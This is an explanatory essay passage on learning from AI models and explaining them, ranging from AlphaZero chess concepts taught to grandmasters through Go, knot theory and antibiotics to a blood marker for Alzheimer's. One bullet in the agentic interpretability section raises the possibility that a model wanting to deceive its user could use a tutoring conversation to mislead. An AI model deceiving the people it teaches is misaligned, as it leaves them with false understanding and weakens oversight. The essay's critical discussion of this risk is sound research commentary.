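| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and the overall rise is large. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave these results only as percentages. It put the fourth grandmaster's final score at 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives the score as 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits only the earlier figure. The discrepancy hardly affects the total.

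A more serious problem is that the published standard error is too small. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and no set of whole-number changes with that pattern and average has a standard error below 0.3. The gain is therefore at best a little under three standard errors above zero. A cruder test, which counts only the eight rises and two falls, gives a p-value of about 0.11. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

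The journal version is also more cautious than the preprint. It warns that the sample is small, calls the result a proof of concept, and adds that the study may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

Priming is a strong rival explanation. After seeing AlphaZero's answers to 12 or 16 puzzles, a player could work out that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong and that a quiet regrouping move was often right. That rule would help on the new puzzles even if the player understood none of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so priming should affect them less than it affects weaker players. But the grandmasters had missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles, so they had plenty of room to learn what sort of answer the puzzles required.

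A control group of other grandmasters could have settled this. They would have studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions, as the control networks did, and then tried the same final puzzles. The lack of this group matters more because student networks trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore taught the networks something broader than the concept, and the grandmasters could have gained in the same way.

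The study scored grandmasters on how often they agreed with AlphaZero and didn't test whether they won more games. Those who agreed more often had become better at predicting AlphaZero, which probably means they play better chess, because AlphaZero is so much stronger. But some of its moves are good only if the player follows them with a long series of precise moves. A person who copied the first move and missed the fifth might do worse than with a simpler plan.

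Chance differences in puzzle difficulty also matter, since one easy puzzle changes the score on a concept by 25 percentage points. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they had limited time to study the lines and, according to the researchers, overthinking may have affected their answers.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, so the study doesn't test explanations in the ordinary sense of stated reasons. The concept vectors determined which positions were grouped together. This is close to the methods that teach novices by choosing good examples, except that the researchers didn't know what the examples taught either. Schut and colleagues have published the puzzles, so another team could run the experiment with a control group.

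### Learning from strong play alone

Go is a natural comparison because many players learned from superhuman programs without anyone first extracting the programs' concepts. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game.

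*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team at the match. Go players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake. Silver also describes how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study and use.

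*Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Young players improved much more than older ones.

Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to test whether the programs had caused the improvement. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to them, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. In a further study from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that players also made more novel moves after such programs appeared, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites the same team as reporting a remarkable increase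 in new opening moves in games from 2018 to 2021.

This is better evidence of lasting change than the chess study, because it comes from real games over several years. But nobody assigned players to the army at random, and soldiers may also have had less time to practise. People can't reliably grade moves at this level, so researchers need a strong program to do it, and a player who memorises a program's openings will score well without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as such a program, which either copying or understanding would produce.

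A controlled experiment suggests that watching can produce some understanding. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had 1,155 people solve puzzles in which they collected points by making ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, but a machine that practised on 1,000 networks found the strategy in less than five minutes.

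The researchers arranged people in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations picked a player from the previous generation to learn from, usually the one with the highest score. They watched and copied that player's moves, but got no explanation.

In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. It spread to people in every group with machines, and in 9 of 15 groups it lasted until the final generation, long after the machines had gone. When the researchers asked people in those groups to write down their approach, about 30–50% in each generation mentioned the strategy, having worked out the principle from the moves alone.

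This strategy can be stated in one sentence, and the scores made its advantage obvious. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people adopt a machine's discovery when it is hard for them to find, easy to learn and clearly better. AlphaZero's concepts meet the first condition but may not meet the other two. A quiet queen move may lead to a win 15 moves later, and a player who sees the win may not connect it with the move.

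### What could an explanation add?

An explanation might speed up learning. Go players had years to study as many positions as they liked, and could try their own moves in a program and see its replies. The grandmasters in the chess study saw at most 16 solved puzzles. If their improvement came from the concepts, grouping positions by concept taught them much faster than general study would have. The student networks support this idea, but they are weak evidence about people, who already have strong habits and learn from far fewer examples.

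An explanation could also help someone decide when an idea applies. A chess player who copies an early bishop move without knowing that it is meant to provoke a pawn move might play it where the opponent has no reason to respond. The player might work out the purpose by seeing several lines from related positions, but an accurate sentence could explain it immediately.

Researchers could separate these benefits by giving one group AlphaZero's lines in random positions, a second group the same number of lines grouped by concept, and a third the grouped lines with a written description. Comparing the first two groups would show how much selecting the examples helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the description adds. The grandmaster study has only the second group. World champions are scarce, so such a trial would probably have to use weaker players, who might not be able to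 learn the same ideas.

### Teaching in conversation

A human coach asks questions, notices what the student has misunderstood, and chooses the next exercise accordingly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models do the same. It defines agentic interpretability as a conversation in which the model actively helps a person understand it, based on its own picture of what they know.

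In their hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model tutors a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The tutor invents a name for a new concept, since no existing word fits it, and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do. The player can ask questions at any point. Schut and colleagues suggest a simpler version without language, in which the player tries a move and AlphaZero shows its reply.

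Kim and colleagues also propose ways to check whether the learner has understood. If the model can label positions by whether a concept applies, the learner can try to predict its labels for new positions. If it can't, researchers can measure progress on the real task, such as a rise in a chess player's Elo rating. The first test needs a baseline, because if a concept applies to 20% of positions, a learner who always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time without having learned anything.

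The paper contains no experiment, and it is frank about several difficulties:

- A model that wants to deceive its user could use the conversation to mislead, so Kim and colleagues recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work.
- Every learner has a different conversation, which makes controlled comparisons difficult.
- Tests with people are expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development.
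- Models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can't always state the rules of their grammar.

The last difficulty seems the most serious for teaching, because a model's account of itself can be confident and wrong, as Karvonen and colleagues found. A chess student could test a claim about a move by playing it out, but a false claim about why the model preferred the move would be much harder to catch.

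### Putting a chess program's moves into words

Some researchers have started to build the language half of such a tutor. Chess programs find excellent moves but don't describe them, while language models write fluently but often play badly. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. They had the chess program Stockfish solve a set of puzzles, gave the solutions to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and told it to write out reasoning that led to them as if it didn't know the answers. They then trained a small language model, C1, on this reasoning, and afterwards rewarded it for finding Stockfish's first move.

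C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, although the model it started from solved almost none. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote C1's lessons, solved 40.8%. C1's higher score isn't very surprising, because the lessons contained Stockfish's answers, which Gemini didn't have during the test. Of the 17 existing models in the comparison, only GPT-5 (76.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (75.4%) beat C1. But C1 used only about 180 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 3,200 for Gemini 3 Pro and 12,000 for GPT-5.

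Tang and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful, but their main test scores only the first move. Stockfish's line shows the best moves but not how the program compared them with the alternatives, so Gemini had to supply the reasons. These may be good chess reasons even if they aren't Stockfish's. That could be enough for a student, who can check many of them on the board. The main results don't measure how often C1's reasons are true, or whether people learn from them.

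The puzzles also involve tactics that already have names, such as forks and pins. C1 therefore puts known ideas into words, which might help a club player. Describing a concept that exists only as a vector in AlphaZero would be harder, because the language model would have no commentary to imitate.

### Do chess concepts survive a new starting position?

A learner needs to know whether a concept is a general principle or a pattern tied to familiar positions. One way to find out is to use Chess960, a form of chess that makes memorised openings useless by randomising the starting order of the back-row pieces. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using a network that chooses moves without searching ahead. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 closer to amateur level.

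The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the network's activations for ordinary positions. They tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. With sparse concept vectors, accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), but only from 77% to 73% for control of the centre. The paper's summary gives the fall as 10–20%, but it was less than 10 percentage points in 14 of the paper's 18 comparisons.

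Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. Their results fit that view, but much of what the probes detected also carried over to Chess960. The network plays Chess960 weakly, which makes it a poor guide to AlphaZero, and people already knew the six concepts. Nobody has tested whether the concepts from AlphaZero carry over in this way, or whether the grandmasters could apply them in Chess960.

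The human concepts also became harder to detect deeper in the network, with accuracy falling from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% in layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a drift towards "alien" thinking, but the last layers may just discard most of the information that the network doesn't need to score a move. Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in late layers of AlphaZero, partly because those layers have the most influence on its moves. If late layers do discard much of the information about the board, a vector found there may identify the right move but contain little of the reason for it.

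## What have explanations revealed in scientific models?

Explanations have led researchers to at least one new theorem and to promising findings in chemistry, medicine and the study of courts. In each case the explanation supplied only a hypothesis, so each finding is only as strong as the test that followed. Scientists can often test an idea from a model without using the model, whereas the chess grandmasters could only compare their answers with AlphaZero's own moves.

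The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict something that people can't predict well.
2. Find out what in the input the model uses.
3. Turn that into a hypothesis that people can state.
4. Test the hypothesis without the model.

The fourth step is essential because the first three describe only a model and its data. Those three steps would have produced the hypothesis that letters at the edge of an X-ray are a sign of disease if they had been applied to the COVID-19 X-ray models.

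### A new quantity for knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots are equivalent if one can be reshaped into the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity shared by all equivalent knots. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others, such as the volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians value connections between the two kinds because algebra and geometry are quite different fields.

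Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for such a connection. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. The geometry therefore contained a lot of information about the signature, but the network's predictions did not show what the relationship was.

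To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers used the plain gradient. If L is the loss, then

importance of measurement xᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots

Three measurements stood out, all describing a tube-shaped surface around the knot. One, λ, describes the route along the knot. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, μ, which describes the route once around the tube. A new network given only these three measurements was about as accurate as the first. That result is better evidence that these measurements matter than the gradient scores are, because it doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method.

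The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a quantity that they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real part, and |μ| is the length of μ. The slope measures how far the grid formed by the two routes is from being right-angled. A simple linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, and the signature was roughly half the slope. For example, one knot has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8, so the slope differs from twice the signature by about 2.6.

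### How the first conjecture failed

The researchers first conjectured that the volume limits this gap. With σ for the signature and two fixed constants, c₁ and c₂, they proposed that every knot of the type they studied satisfies

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The researchers then looked for counterexamples by building about 36,000 unusual knots from braids, and found some.

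*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper with the proofs, shows how the conjecture fails. If three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, giving them q full twists changes the slope by about −9q but changes twice the signature by only about −8q, so the gap between the two grows by about q. The volume, however, stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap will exceed any limit that the conjecture allows.

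The theorem they eventually proved has an extra term:

|2σ − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is, roughly, how far one can go in every direction from any point before the space around the knot closes up on itself. Heavy twisting makes it small, which raises the limit on the right-hand side. It is rarely small for ordinary knots, which explains why the false conjecture fitted the data so well. High accuracy on millions of ordinary knots did not reveal the exceptions. The gradient scores may still have helped to repair the conjecture, because the injectivity radius was among the next most important measurements after the first three.

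### How much did the network contribute?

Google DeepMind (2021), whose researchers built the network, says attribution guided the mathematician Marc Lackenby to the natural slope. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, gives the network less credit. He says it only showed that a relationship existed and cut the list of measurements to three. People chose the inputs and what to predict from them, created the datasets, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem.

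Davis also argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only 12 measurements and almost 3 million knots. This is plausible, but he didn't run the comparison. The signature isn't a linear function of the three measurements, so linear regression might have missed much of the relationship. He is right that everyone involved had a reason to emphasize AI's role, because it made the work famous.

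A second result from the same project is better evidence that an explanation can show experts something new. It concerned a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain polynomial can be calculated from a certain graph, a network of points and links. Some of these graphs have over 360,000 points, far too many for a person to study. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the polynomial, then used gradients to pick out the parts of each graph that mattered most to the prediction. One type of link appeared in these parts more often than expected, although the network had never received labels for the types. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph in two, and they proved that every graph has at least one such split that gives the right polynomial.

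Davis accepts that the mathematicians hadn't anticipated this clue and that ordinary statistics would not have produced it. The original conjecture would follow if every split of this kind worked. When the paper appeared, the researchers had checked this for about 3 million graphs from smaller cases and 130,000 from larger ones, but had not proved it. The first conjecture about knots had similar support and turned out to be false.

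### Antibiotics tested in the laboratory

Chemists can test whether a molecule kills bacteria, though they can't prove it beforehand. Wong and colleagues ran such tests in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023). They trained a network on laboratory results and applied it to more than 12 million compounds, according to Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023). They looked for compounds that the network predicted would kill bacteria without harming human cells, and identified each one's rationale, the part of the molecule that accounted for the prediction.

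The researchers then tested 283 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. They had used the rationales to identify several structural classes, which are families of molecules that share a part. Compounds from these classes were over-represented among those that worked. One class was active against two types of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

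These tests show whether the compounds kill bacteria in a dish and in mice, regardless of why the network selected them, but not whether the compounds are safe and effective in people. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds work by destroying a gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to store energy.

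The explanation's contribution is harder to judge. Researchers could have used the network's scores alone to choose individual compounds to test. Knowing a shared substructure also lets chemists design new molecules that contain it. The over-representation suggests that the substructures were a useful guide, but molecules that share one part often share others, which might account for the activity instead. A more direct test would be to alter only the substructure and see whether the molecule still kills bacteria.

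### Faces that predict a judge's decision

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied hearings in North Carolina at which judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's police photograph alone. Its AUROC was only 0.625 (0.5 is chance), but the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention were detained at a rate 20.4 percentage points higher than the quarter with the lowest. The detention rates of people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

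A heatmap highlighting a cheek would not have shown what the network had learned about judges, so Ludwig and Mullainathan used a form of counterfactual explanation. A second network generated realistic faces, and a program gradually altered each face to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. In one pair, the prediction was 13% for one version of the face and 41% for the other. Two real photographs would also have differed in many irrelevant ways.

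To avoid the risk of reading their own ideas into these pairs, which they call the Rorschach test problem, the researchers showed them to 54 paid participants. The participants guessed which face in each pair was more likely to belong to someone the judge would detain, and were told the right answer each time. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them then said the faces differed in how well groomed the person looked. The researchers repeated the process with a network trained to ignore grooming as far as possible. This time, about 22% of the comments described a wider or heavier face.

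Other participants rated the real photographs for both features, which made it possible to test the features without the network. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants overall. The detention rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for defendants rated one standard deviation (a typical difference) better groomed, and 2.8 points lower for those rated one standard deviation heavier.

The researchers had also kept 19,009 cases locked away until the journal accepted the article. The main findings were similar in those cases. Holding back data this way is good protection against the common problem of researchers trying many analyses and reporting the one that happens to work.

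The evidence is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. After the researchers controlled for demographics, facial features known from earlier psychology, and people's guesses about the judge, the effect of a heavy face barely changed, while the effect of grooming fell by about half and was only marginally significant. Together, the two features leave most of the network's predictions unexplained.

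The locked-away cases also don't show that judges respond to these features. They came from the same county as the original cases, so anything else that goes with a neat appearance in one set would go with it in the other. This could include details of the arrest, which judges hear but the researchers didn't have. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether the features cause judges' decisions, but they ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge and a program varied the defendants' faces at random. People were more likely to detain the less groomed and the less heavy-faced defendants. This is evidence that the features affected these people's decisions in an imaginary court, but it doesn't show that they affect real judges.

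The method also can't find an idea that nobody has words for, because it relies on participants to name what they see. It would have been little help with the unnamed concepts from AlphaZero.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's in the blood

The fourth case used a model's internal features, but the evidence is much weaker. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built Pleiades, a model that processes fragments of DNA found in blood. It uses both their sequence and their methylation, chemical marks that affect which genes are active. The company trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

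Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, then investigated what the classifier relied on in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pleiades's last layer and used gradients to find the features that contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. Other scientists already used fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

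To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates. They compared it with similar classifiers built from the types of measurement used in earlier work, on 25 people from a separate study:

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
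| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With only 25 people, the true figure for fragment length could be barely above chance. The intervals also overlap widely, so the table is only weak evidence that fragment length works better than methylation.

All of these figures come from Goodfire, which lists Prima Mente among its customers. Goodfire is also the only source for the claim, in its *Life Sciences*, that this was the "first major finding" in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering such a model, and "major" seems premature. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says tests in larger groups are under way. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, but that figure describes the full model and is not a test of the idea about fragment length.

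### Telling a discovery from an artefact

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict the disease only because it is linked to something else, such as how the samples were collected. This is the central risk of the procedure, because a model uses whatever predicts the label, and an explanation can't show whether that is a fact about nature or a spurious signal. A better explanation method will find more of what the model uses, including spurious signals.

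In an invented example, a laboratory handles most patients' blood late and most healthy people's blood promptly. Late handling often changes the length of the fragments, which the disease doesn't affect.

| | Patients with unusual lengths | Healthy people with unusual lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Blood handled late | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Blood handled promptly | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Everyone | 37 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

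Diagnosing the disease from fragment length would give the right answer for 74 of the 100 people. A faithful explanation of a model trained on these data would highlight fragment length, and data from the same laboratory on 100 new people would give much the same result. The effect disappears only in a comparison of patients and healthy people whose blood was handled in the same way, because the proportions for the two groups are equal in both rows.

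New data help to separate a discovery from an artefact only if the suspected artefact is no longer correlated with the label. Goodfire's test on a separate group of 25 people partly meets this condition, because the samples came from another study, which collected them differently. The test would still not detect an artefact that both studies shared. A better test would use blood taken from patients and healthy people in the same clinics, handled in the same way, and processed by a laboratory that did not know who was ill.

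The strongest check, when possible, is to change only the suspected cause. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this with faces in their imaginary court, and chemists can do it with part of a molecule. Researchers can't give people Alzheimer's to see what happens to their DNA, but they could take blood from healthy volunteers and wait to see who becomes ill. That would at least rule out any effect of the diagnosis or treatment on the samples.

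### When the model writes out a proof

The knot theorem does not have this problem, because its proof covers every knot of the relevant type, including those unlike any in the dataset. The idea for it could have come from a spurious pattern in the data, as the false conjecture partly did, but anyone who doubts the theorem can check the proof without examining the network.

The knot network produced only predictions, so people had to work out what it had found before they could prove anything. Some newer models write out mathematical arguments themselves, as in the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Readers can check such a proof by checking whether each step follows from the ones before, without an account of the model's internal features. The written argument may not match the computation that produced it, but it can still be a valid proof, just as a path through a maze proves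 that there is a way out however the program found it.

Someone still has to check the proof. Software can do this if the proof is in a formal language, but a person then has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. Until mathematicians or such software have checked a manuscript, its result is only a claim by the company that released it. Even a correct proof can fail to give people the idea that makes a result useful. The natural slope gave mathematicians a new quantity to use on other problems, which they might not have got from a long calculation that only proved the inequality.

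A written argument settles much less outside mathematics. A language model could argue fluently that fragment length should reveal Alzheimer's, and a biologist might find no mistake in the argument, but researchers would still have to collect and compare blood samples to test the claim.
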